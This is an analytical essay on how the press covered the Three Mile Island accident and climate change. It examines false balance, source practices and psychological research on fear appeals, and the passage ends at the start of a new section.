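Reporters might have coped better if they had found someone outside the utility and the government who could explain a reactor. Two scientists who opposed nuclear power, Ernest Sternglass and George Wald, held a press conference on Thursday and left. Reporters who called the local anti-nuclear group over the weekend reached an answering service, which told them that everyone had gone away until it was safe to return. Hundreds of industry specialists were staying in nearby motels, but the industry's trade association gave no interviews. The NRC did not assign a technical expert to the press until Monday night.

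Without access to experts, reporters relied on public relations staff. In The Nation's *Grace Under Pressure in Harrisburg*, Curtis Wilkie of the *Boston Globe* calls it the worst case of pack journalism he had ever seen, with reporters believing whatever the staff told them. Others defended the pack because reporters had pooled drawings and library books to work out what had happened inside the reactor, which they could hardly have done alone.

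Many journalists also wanted fewer people making statements. A *New York Times* editorial on Friday pleaded with the authorities to coordinate what they said, and on Saturday they did. Charles Mohr, one of the paper's own reporters, disagreed, saying that nothing should be done to cut off any source. Contradictory statements frighten people and may prompt them to flee, but a single spokesman leaves reporters with nobody to check him against. Under indexing, outside critics normally get some coverage when officials disagree in public. At Three Mile Island the officials disagreed for three days, but reporters had hardly any critics in town to quote.

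Few reporters could judge the answers they did get. Sandman and Paden estimated from questionnaires they handed out that about a third were bewildered and nearly a quarter depended on a single expert, with whom they checked each answer before they could ask a follow-up question. Only a handful had known much about nuclear power beforehand, and the rest taught themselves. Ben Livingood, a political reporter from Allentown, consulted an engineer at Penn State and was soon drawing diagrams of the bubble on cocktail napkins for his colleagues. About 40 science journalists came, perhaps a fifth of all those in the country, but their breaking news stories were much like everyone else's. Reporters praised Mattson's explanation of how the accident had begun as the clearest they had heard, although it was a single sentence of well over a hundred words, full of terms such as feedwater, pressurizers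 and containment pressure.

Reporters had the most trouble with radiation. A millirem is a unit of dose, the amount of radiation a person has absorbed, weighted for its effect on the body. A figure in millirems an hour is a rate, and means little without a place and a length of time. Someone exposed to 1,200 millirems an hour for one minute receives 20 millirems, but a full day's exposure would bring 28,800. The helicopter crew had measured the 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the stack, so neither dose applied to anyone in Middletown, the nearest town. Many reporters mixed up the hourly dose in a passing plume, the total dose to a person who stayed in town, and the continuing dose from radioactive iodine that lodges in the thyroid.

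The utility made things worse by likening the leaks to medical X-rays, its favourite comparison. A chest X-ray exposes only part of the body, while a cloud of gas exposes all of it. According to Sandman and Paden, someone standing naked at the plant's north gate for the whole week would have absorbed about 85 millirems, less than the difference between a year's natural radiation in Harrisburg and in Denver. This comparison is better because readers can understand it without knowing what a millirem is, but it was published months after residents had to decide whether to leave.

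### Whether the press sensationalised

In April 1979 President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. The commission set up a task force on the public's right to information, which analyzed the content of the first week's coverage by television networks, wire services and major newspapers. Coders marked passages as alarming or reassuring. Of the passages that clearly leaned one way, 60 percent were reassuring. When the researchers excluded complaints about poor information and residents' general expressions of fear, leaving only technical passages, 73 percent were reassuring and 27 percent alarming.

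These figures contradict the common belief that reporters caused a panic, but they are weak evidence against it. Coders would probably count an official's statement that the chance of a catastrophic meltdown was "very remote" as reassuring, though it might have alarmed a parent in Middletown who had never thought about a meltdown. Officials also supplied most of the technical statements, and the NRC's transcripts show that it worked to keep its public information reassuring. The high share of reassuring statements may therefore reflect what reporters' sources wanted to say rather than restraint by the reporters.

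It is also unclear what the coverage should have matched, because assessments of the damage kept changing. The same front page could look sensational or restrained depending on when someone judged it. The NRC played down its worries in public. Reporters suspected this and made its statements sound graver, which Sandman and Paden think brought the news roughly into line with what the agency privately feared. Within weeks, NRC staff testified that those fears had been excessive and that the core was less damaged than they had thought. But in the 1980s, engineers found that fuel had melted.

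The Kemeny commission found no systematic cover-up, but it criticised the utility for minimising the accident on the first day and the NRC for exaggerated stories later in the week. It concluded that the heavy coverage was justified and that the media "generally attempted to give a balanced presentation", apart from a few irresponsible reports and some sensational images. But it judged that the public had been "poorly served", because the sources were confused and the reporters did not understand them. Many stories about radiation releases were too garbled to be useful. Sandman worked on both the task force and the magazine article, so their close agreement is not independent confirmation.

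Critics have sometimes overstated the verdict of a government task force. The Los Angeles Times wrote under its headline that the task force had found reporting on the accident "abysmally inadequate". The task force used that phrase for the coverage of radiation, which failed to explain the subject well. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that reporters exaggerated the danger.

Television had a different weakness. In the week after the accident, ABC's evening news aired 39 interviews about it. Fifteen were with local residents, nine with NRC sources, nine with politicians, three with the utility and one with a radiation expert. Sandman and Paden thought it legitimate to report residents' fear, but objected when it replaced information about the reactor. Their example is a dairy farmer who told ABC that an inspector had found no iodine in his milk, but that he wouldn't drink it anyway.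 ABC let him present both the official finding and the case against it, and no one in the story assessed either.

### Nuclear frames and public opinion

Reporters already had ways to describe the accident. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier and made the word "meltdown" widely known. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani's *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989) traces ideas about nuclear power from 1945 onward in television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns. It groups these ideas into "packages", each with a central frame and images and catchphrases that evoke it.

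For two decades, a package that presented nuclear power as progress and associated danger with bombs had almost no competition. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes this "peaceful atom" as almost a sedative against fear of nuclear weapons. When part of the core melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, the national media paid little attention. By 1979, rival packages had become established. In the one Gamson and Modigliani call "public accountability", companies put profit ahead of safety and officials fail to control them. In "runaway", people have built something they can no longer control, and the mood is fatalistic, with a good deal of gallows humour. Reporters in Harrisburg made many such jokes, including a weather forecast of partly cloudy with a 40 percent chance of survival.

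Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes these two frames as dominant after the accident, citing a *Time* cover with an ominous picture of the plant and the words "Nuclear Nightmare". The conflicting statements fit the first frame and the bubble fit the second, but neither frame easily accounted for engineers who were guessing in good faith.

Gamson and Modigliani warn against concluding that the frames turned Americans against nuclear power. They treat media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems, in which journalists draw on ideas already in circulation and audiences combine the news with their own experience and conversations. In polls, support for nuclear power had begun to fall before the accident, and it partly recovered when the burst of publicity ended. Gamson and Modigliani think the media's packages help explain such shifts in opinion, but they don't claim that the packages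 caused them.

### Safety rules and reactor orders

The accident had clear effects on safety. The Kemeny commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment, and found that operators had been badly prepared for the accident. The NRC ordered utilities to improve training, rewrite emergency procedures and make control rooms easier to read. From 1980 it also required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. In December 1979 the utilities founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sent teams to compare plants and later accredited training programmes. Its members had a strong motive to police one another, because a second accident at any plant could have threatened them all.

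*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, which treats the accident as a precedent for a damaging but not catastrophic AI failure, credits a worried public with winning more regulation. Public pressure probably helped, but the reforms closely match the faults that investigators found, and they included technical changes, such as better valve indicators, that frightened residents had not asked for. Coverage may have mattered most earlier, by making a presidential inquiry hard to avoid. The Fermi accident had led to no similar inquiry, but it released no significant radiation beyond the plant and forced nobody from home, which may also explain the difference.

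The decline in reactor orders is much harder to attribute to the accident, because orders had almost stopped before it happened in March 1979. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity had slowed, interest rates had risen and plants were costing far more than planned.

*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet, and estimates that continued growth could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. But the fleet did grow for some years after the accident, because plants already under construction kept opening through the 1980s. The estimate also depends on how many reactors utilities would have ordered without the accident, and orders in the late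 1970s give little reason to expect a boom. A letter in Physics Today's *Nuclear Power's Costs and Perils* argues that cost mattered more.

The two explanations overlap, because the accident raised costs. Utilities had to alter half-built plants to meet the new rules while paying interest on their debt, and opponents had more grounds to fight licences in court. The accident probably made a recovery in orders less likely. France, where courts and local opponents had far less power to obstruct the government's programme, kept building plants.

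## Climate change: equal time for a minority of experts

Reporters covering climate change had thousands of experts to question, whereas those at Three Mile Island could find hardly any independent ones. In 1988 two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and scientists from around the world assess the research for it every few years. In its second assessment, in 1996, the panel found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and later studies of climate scientists and their papers put agreement on a human contribution at about 97 percent. Yet for years many American newspaper stories presented the cause of global warming as a dispute between two evenly matched camps. Critics argue that this false balance misled readers and helped governments put off action. Researchers have good evidence that it can mislead readers, but much weaker evidence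 that it delayed action.

### Counting balanced articles

The best-known evidence comes from *Balance as bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff. They searched for "global warming" in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002: the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They excluded opinion columns, letters, book reviews, and the style, property and sports sections. From the remaining 3,543 news articles, they took about every sixth one in date order, for a sample of 636. They coded what each article said about the cause of warming and about what to do. In a pilot test, they agreed on 93 percent of their codes.

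Of the 340 articles that discussed the cause of warming, 179 (53 percent) gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the rise in temperature. Another 35 percent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution. Six percent emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and 6 percent presented only the case for it. The Boykoffs considered the 35 percent closest to the science because those stories reported the dissent without giving it equal weight, which is close to weight-of-evidence reporting.

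A 1995 *Washington Post* story, published ahead of a United Nations climate conference, reported the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country at risk from rising seas, and then quoted Piers Corbyn, a London weather forecaster. Corbyn predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the greenhouse theory as the biggest scientific gaffe of the century. A 1992 *Los Angeles Times* story reported that "some scientists" believed carbon dioxide was overheating the planet, while "skeptics" saw no evidence of it. Readers could not tell from that wording which group was larger.

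In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution to warming. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that human activity was already warming the planet, North America had a severe drought, and George H. W. Bush promised during his presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Equal treatment became common in 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became regular sources. The Boykoffs cite research by Lee Wilkins, who found that scientists were the most quoted sources in 1988 but government officials overtook them in 1989 and 1990. This fits indexing, since officials began to cite doubts about the science and reporters covered those doubts.

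Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) added television coverage in a later article, *Climate change and journalistic norms*, and explained why reporters found the two-sided story so convenient. A reporter on deadline often cannot judge a technical claim, and quotes an opponent instead of checking it. Two scientists who disagree also give the story personalities and conflict, which a gradual rise in temperature does not. Editors prefer something new, and a fresh rebuttal gives reporters a new development to report on an old subject.

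Companies that opposed limits on emissions took advantage of these habits. A draft plan leaked in 1998 shows that a group from big oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media relations. The group would judge its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Such a campaign is most useful when the evidence is strong, because without dissenters to quote, reporters would have only one side to report.

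The 53 percent figure probably overstates how much of the coverage was false balance, because the Boykoffs compared every year's coverage with a consensus that was still forming. In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that emissions would cause warming. But it said the warming observed so far could be largely natural, and that scientists would probably not detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. A reporter who gave a natural explanation equal weight in 1991 may therefore have been close to the official view, at least about past temperatures. That defence is much weaker for coverage after the 1996 assessment, and the gap between newspapers and the Boykoffs' benchmark was still statistically significant every year from 1996 to 2002.

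### Separating the science from the remedy

On the Boykoffs' second measure, 78 percent of the 367 articles that discussed what to do about warming gave roughly equal attention to a range of responses, from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Eleven percent favoured caution or voluntary measures, and another 11 percent favoured immediate, mandatory action. The Boykoffs counted the 78 percent as biased too, because they believed scientists had reached "general consensus that immediate and mandatory actions are necessary".

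The science journalist John Fleck objected to this in *The Media and Climate Change*, a 2005 post on his blog, Inkstain. He pointed out that the IPCC assesses evidence for policymakers and leaves them to decide what to do and when. On the Boykoffs' definition, quoting someone in favour of voluntary cuts counted as false balance. Their opening example was a *Washington Post* story from December 2002 about officials in George W. Bush's administration, who cited uncertainties about warming and urged caution. Fleck argued that this was not false balance, because the reporter was covering a policy and the reasons its supporters gave for it.

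The Boykoffs had some support for their claim of consensus. In 1990 more than 700 scientists reviewed the IPCC's first assessment in Geneva and issued a declaration urging countries to act immediately. Two years later, 160 countries signed a climate convention, agreeing that a lack of full certainty should not be a reason for delay. But the declaration was not a research finding, and the convention was an agreement among governments. The choice between mandatory and voluntary cuts depends on what they cost, who pays and how much people care about harm to later generations. Climatologists have no special authority on these questions, so the 78 percent figure does not measure false balance.

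The objection does not affect the figure for the cause of warming, as Fleck later said explicitly. By 2008 Maxwell Boykoff was himself separating the two questions. He argued that there was a clear scientific consensus on the human contribution, but that calling climate change a "serious threat" was a judgement open to legitimate debate. Writing on Inkstain that year, Fleck welcomed the change and acknowledged that the 2004 paper had found significant problems in how journalists described the science.

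A single quotation can mix science and policy. The officials in the *Post* story defended their policy with a claim about how much scientists knew. As a reader replied to Fleck, the reporter could have checked that claim and left the policy to the politicians.

Fleck also relayed a point from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. that surveys repeatedly showed Americans accepting that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. If so, false balance had not persuaded most people that warming was unreal, and could not have blocked action in that way. The same reader answered with a Fox News poll in which 35 percent blamed human behaviour for climate change and 24 percent blamed a combination of human and natural causes. The total of 59 percent was a majority, but well short of scientists' near-unanimity. People can also believe in warming yet think that experts are divided about it or that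 it can wait, so coverage could still have made the problem seem less certain or less urgent than scientists thought it was.

### A different pattern after 2005

Maxwell Boykoff's follow-up study covered American and British newspapers from 2003 to 2006. He found that American coverage still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but that the divergence declined over the next two years. British coverage showed no significant divergence in any of the four years.

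*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) updated earlier research with a much larger random sample of 4,856 articles, published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 2,662 took a discernible position on what causes climate change. Ninety percent accurately presented humans as a significant cause, 5.6 percent gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 4.2 percent treated the human contribution as negligible. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82 percent, and highest in 2015, at 96 percent. The 2010 low followed a failed attempt at a binding treaty in Copenhagen and the theft of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Sceptics presented the emails as evidence of misconduct.

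McAllister and colleagues concluded that it was "time to retire blanket statements" about the dominance of balanced coverage. They were partly addressing other scholars, who had cited the 2004 paper 808 times since 2016, often as evidence about current news, although the newest articles in its sample were from 2002.

The 53 percent and the 5.6 percent are not directly comparable. The later sample included letters and editorials, which the Boykoffs had left out. McAllister and colleagues also counted an article as accurate if it took the human cause for granted, as in a report on a senator's plans to cut emissions. Such articles become more common when politicians turn from the science to legislation, even if reporters handle scientific disputes as they did before. But coding alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The share of balanced articles was 6.9 percent in the *New York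 Times* and 3.9 percent in the *Washington Post*.

The least accurate newspapers were conservative ones outside the United States. Accuracy was 71 percent in Canada's *National Post* and in Sydney's *Daily Telegraph* with its Sunday edition, and 73 percent in Britain's *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday*. It was 95 percent in the *Guardian* and *Observer* and 97 percent in the *Toronto Star*. In the *National Post*, 20 percent of relevant articles treated the human contribution as negligible, while 9 percent gave both explanations equal weight. The *Daily Mail* had almost the same split. Much of the inaccurate material in these papers was therefore one-sided, and a rule against false balance would not have changed it.

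The American sample consisted of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *USA Today*. It left out the *Wall Street Journal*, so it had no newspaper with a conservative editorial page, and it included no television or websites. The improvement is well documented for only part of the American press. McAllister and colleagues also mention a study by Wetts (2020), which found that the *New York Times*, *USA Today* and the *Wall Street Journal* gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those calling for it. Opponents had meanwhile shifted some of their arguments from the cause of warming to the cost or futility of particular policies, and a count of statements about causes misses those newer arguments.

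### How often contrarians appeared

Another way to measure balance is to count people instead of arguments. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 prominent "contrarians", people who publicly reject mainstream conclusions about climate change, with 386 of the most cited climate scientists. They searched for both groups in about 100,000 English-language articles on climate change, published in newspapers, magazines, news sites and blogs up to 2016. The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49 percent more than the 17,530 in which the scientists appeared.

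The gap almost disappeared in the 30 mainstream outlets the researchers selected, where contrarians appeared in 2,482 articles and scientists in 2,463. Many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, whom reporters might quote for reasons unrelated to science. When Petersen and colleagues compared only the 224 contrarians who had published research on climate change with the 224 most cited scientists, the scientists appeared in only 38 percent more mainstream articles (2,235 against 1,619), although their research had received 7.6 times as many citations.

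Contrarians thus got most of their advantage from outlets outside the mainstream, including blogs with little editorial checking. The headline of UC Merced's press release, *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows*, obscures this difference, because "false balance" does not describe a blog that publishes only contrarians.

The way Petersen and colleagues chose the two groups also favoured their result. They took contrarians from the speakers at a sceptics' conference, the lead authors on a sceptics' report and the people profiled on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. People usually get onto such lists by being active in public. They chose the scientists by citations, whether or not those scientists had ever spoken to a reporter. Climate scientists also greatly outnumber contrarians, so journalists can spread their interviews across many researchers outside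 the 386 studied. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their totals show that a few hundred contrarians were very visible, but not what share of all expert comment came from contrarians.

The totals are also a poor measure of how reporters treated these people, and equal totals across thousands of articles don't mean that a typical article gave the two sides equal space. The researchers read 2,256 articles from six mainstream outlets more closely and found that most only mentioned the person, without an interview or a quotation. Only about 7 percent named members of both groups, or 12 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*. The true share of two-sided stories was probably higher, since a reporter could pair a listed contrarian with an unlisted scientist.

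### How paired experts affect readers

Psychologists have tested in experiments whether balanced stories mislead readers. Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and their colleagues did so using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Participants read newspaper articles that gave either only the dominant expert view that there is no link, or both that view and claims of a link. Those who read the balanced version thought experts were more divided and less certain.

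Other early results were less consistent. Corbett and Durfee (2004) found that mentioning studies with opposite results in an article about one study changed how certain readers thought the science was, but adding a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect. Jensen and Hurley (2012) gave people pairs of articles on scientific controversies and found that disagreement between the articles increased uncertainty about one issue and reduced it about another.

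In all these experiments, participants had to infer the state of expert opinion from the articles. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether balance would still mislead people who could see the exact tally of opinions. He began with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given an unnamed film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. The estimates of those who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The difference between the groups was about a third of a standard deviation in the first two versions of the experiment, and 0.59 standard deviations in a third version,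 where participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it.

Koehler then used real answers from a panel of leading American economists. He showed each of about 400 participants one of four statements and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93 percent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. They were more divided on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38 percent agreeing and 36 percent disagreeing. Half the participants saw only the percentages, while the others also read a comment from one economist on each side.

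Participants estimated the probability that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. They could have calculated it by squaring each percentage and adding the results, which gives about 87 percent for the carbon tax (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²) and about 35 percent for the minimum wage. Koehler combined their estimates with two other ratings of agreement. The paired comments substantially reduced perceived agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists accepted, but barely affected it on those that divided them. The comments also made participants less likely to say that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy.

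Koehler suggests several reasons but did not test them against one another. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know someone chose it because it was unusual. They may also infer from two comments that there are two camps of similar size, or be left with a feeling of conflict that makes everything seem less certain. Koehler avoided scientific topics and subjects on which people hold strong views, so his results don't show how a committed Republican or Democrat would react to a balanced story about the climate.

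In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that participants who read a contrarian argument thought there was less expert consensus, even when they also read the consensus view. This happened whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. The drop disappeared when participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which described how strongly experts agreed. In some cases, belief in climate change and perceived consensus rose.

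The apparent contradiction between Imundo and Rapp's result and Koehler's may come from the different comparisons their experiments made. Koehler gave all his participants a tally that served as a perfect weight-of-evidence statement, and varied the comments. This showed that the comments did some damage despite the tally. But he had no group that read the comments without the tally, so he could not show how much damage it prevented, which may have been most of it.

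Other studies suggest that such statements help, though how much depends on their wording and presentation. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports that they reduced some of the uncertainty caused by conflicting claims. Kortenkamp and Basten (2015) found that a vague phrase, such as calling an expert "one of the few who disagrees", did not fully undo the effect of balance. Dixon and his colleagues found that figures on expert agreement about vaccines offset more of the effect of balance on readers' own beliefs when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists. Readers may too easily ignore a percentage printed below a vivid quotation from a dissenter.

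### Did false balance delay climate policy?

Boykoff and Boykoff wrote in 2004 that the gap between newspapers and scientists had "played a significant role" in the lack of international action. They added in a footnote that they did not mean a simple, linear cause. They measured neither public opinion nor policy. The experiments support one step of the argument, that balanced stories can make experts seem more divided. The argument also requires that this impression lasted outside the laboratory, that it reduced public demand for action, and that governments would otherwise have done more.

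The order of events makes it doubtful that balanced coverage caused the American government to resist binding commitments. The government was already resisting them in 1990, the year such coverage became common. At the Geneva conference that November, it argued that the evidence was too unclear to justify strong measures. Officials were also the most quoted sources in the news, so newspapers may have passed on the government's doubts rather than created them.

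Opponents of a treaty had economic objections too. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any agreement that exempted developing countries from commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. When George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, his spokesman gave much the same two reasons. A senator could have accepted everything the IPCC had published about the cause of warming and still voted for the 1997 resolution.

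Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys to track Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. They compared changes in that concern with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, statements by political elites, campaigning by advocacy groups and the state of the economy. Elite statements and the economy had the largest effects, while the spread of scientific information had very little. The amount of news coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on elite statements and the economy.

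In *Time to Wake Up* (2021), Deborah Guber and her colleagues studied the partisan battle among political elites over climate change by analyzing speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015. They found that legislators adapted what they said to news stories and outside events. News coverage may therefore have affected the public indirectly, by influencing the politicians from whom voters took their cues.

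Voters also react to the other party's politicians. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined why Republicans had become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They measured scepticism using nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 and tracked possible causes in the news with automated content analysis. Scepticism was associated with party cues, especially those from Democrats. They interpret this as a backlash, in which Republicans saw prominent Democrats endorse the science and moved the other way. A third factor, such as a climate bill in Congress, could have driven both trends, so they also ran a survey experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, which further supported a causal effect.

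Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives disagree with the scientific consensus. Exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their rejection of evolution. A general distrust of science therefore doesn't seem to explain their doubts about climate change. Tesler also found that public opinion about warming varied with the prevalence of ideological cues over time, across countries and in an experiment.

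Some campaigners think this research puts too little blame on organised denial. In the Breakthrough Institute debate *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?*, George Marshall responded to an essay in which Merkley and Stecula blamed liberal elites for the polarisation. He argued that a confident performer with a good story will always be more persuasive than a nervous scientist who has to add caveats. Counting cues in the news would not detect that difference in persuasiveness. Koehler's experiments make it plausible, because single comments affected people who already had the full tally. Party cues and false balance can also come from the same quotation, as when a Republican senator tells a reporter that the science is unsettled.

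The parties remained far apart even when, according to the later newspaper studies, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* described the science accurately in more than 90 percent of relevant articles. If balanced stories in leading newspapers had been the main cause of Republican scepticism, it should have stopped growing, or at least slowed, once those stories became rare. Earlier coverage may have had lasting effects, however, and many Republicans read neither paper. On Merkley and Stecula's account, even an accurate story could deepen a Republican reader's doubts if a leading Democrat was explaining the science.

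## Climate change: what alarming coverage does to readers

Accurate stories about climate change can differ in how frightening they are. In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the famines, plagues and lethal heat that unchecked emissions could bring. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected that the article overstated some of the science and that a sense of doom could paralyse readers. Wallace-Wells thought complacency was the greater danger. They disagreed partly about how fear affects an audience, which psychologists had been testing since the 1950s, mostly with health messages.

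### Controlling the danger or the fear

In some of those experiments, frightening messages made people more likely to follow advice. In others, they had no effect or made people less likely to follow it. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, tried to explain both results in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). According to her extended parallel process model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems slight, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

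People who believe that a remedy works and that they can carry it out act to reduce the danger. Those who doubt either try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that someone is trying to manipulate them. For example, a city might write to two families about lead in their water pipes. It sends one family a filter with instructions, and they fit it. The other family's letter only describes what lead does to children's brains. Those parents can't afford new pipes, so they may well decide that the city is exaggerating.

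The same message can also affect people differently. Training material from The Communication Initiative includes a smoking advertisement that shows only the threat, and predicts that the advertisement will probably work for non-smokers, who already know how to avoid the danger, and fail for smokers, who need to know how to quit. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), Witte applied the model to environmental as well as health risks.

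### What health campaigns show

The largest test of these ideas, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), supports only part of the model. It combined results from 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a less frightening message or none. The fear appeals shifted a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

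Fear appeals worked better when they included efficacy information, described the harm as both severe and likely to affect the recipient, or asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, instead of a lasting habit. They also worked better on audiences with more women. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even without efficacy information. Some people may still have controlled their fear instead of the danger, but too few to reverse the average. Researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples, so the analysis mainly tests the effects of frightening content rather than fear itself.

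Witte's model treats response efficacy (whether a remedy works) and self-efficacy (whether people can carry it out) as equally necessary. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons, examined them separately. The average effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.35 standard deviations when the message stated that the remedy worked, and 0.18 when it did not say whether it worked. Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive average effect, of 0.23. Reassuring people that they could carry out the remedy made no significant difference. These figures come mostly from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, and only one study varied the two kinds of efficacy information independently. Still, they suggest that evidence that a remedy works strengthens a warning more than encouragement does.

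Most of this research concerns choices that individuals make about their own health. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Scare Tactics Work?* describes an earlier version of Tannenbaum's analysis, which covered behaviour such as brushing teeth, using condoms and giving up smoking. About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were also about health. The average effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer and only 0.06 for those about the environment or society. The 0.06 comes from just 11 comparisons on a mixture of topics, so it is at best a rough guide to climate messages. It is still a good reason not to assume that the larger health effects apply to them.

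Researchers have also measured what people think and intend far more often than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. The only one that measured behaviour compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

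### Why climate change is a harder case

An honest reporter can't tell readers that their own efforts will remove the danger of climate change, and the same difficulty arises in experiments with stories about AI and extinction. Smokers who quit reduce their own risk of cancer whatever anyone else does, but people who sell their cars reduce global emissions by too little to protect their own homes from a flood. Anyone who gave up spray cans in 1975 had an equally small effect on the ozone layer, though switching deodorants cost almost nothing. The remedies a reporter can describe are mostly collective, such as laws, new technology and agreements between countries, so readers have to judge whether those would work and whether other people would go along with them.

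*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies, one of pictures of climate change and one of icons, the places and things that people associate with it. Frightening images attracted attention and made the issue seem important, but they also tended to make people feel powerless to do anything about it. The researchers concluded that fear is generally a poor way to engage people personally. However, the studies relied on what people said about their reactions, and people who feel powerless after seeing such images may still vote for a carbon tax.

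The evidence that alarming coverage can backfire comes mainly from two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer in 2011. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read an article that began with facts from the IPCC. For half the students, the article ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the rest it ended with possible solutions. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they had earlier agreed with statements such as "people get what they deserve". Feinberg and Willer reasoned that a catastrophe that harms innocent people threatens the belief that the world is fair, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the catastrophe.

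The researchers tested this explanation on 45 volunteers. Half of them first unscrambled sentences about justice, to bring to mind the belief that justice prevails. All then watched a video in which global warming endangered children. Afterwards, those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice were more sceptical about global warming than the others and less willing to change how they lived.

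Both samples were very small. With about 48 students reading each version, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.57 standard deviations, roughly twice the average effect Tannenbaum and colleagues found. Detecting that the effect depends on a belief about justice would take many more people. The two articles also differed in both how frightening they were and whether they offered a solution, so comparing them can't separate the effect of fear from that of hopelessness.

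Feinberg and Willer later accepted the criticism about sample size. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), a replication plan written with two colleagues, they described the original studies as underpowered and proposed new ones with 6,860 participants. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues retested three other highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they were persuasive. Feinberg and Willer's experiments are therefore a weak basis for the common advice that frightening climate stories make people deny the problem.

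### A test in 63 countries

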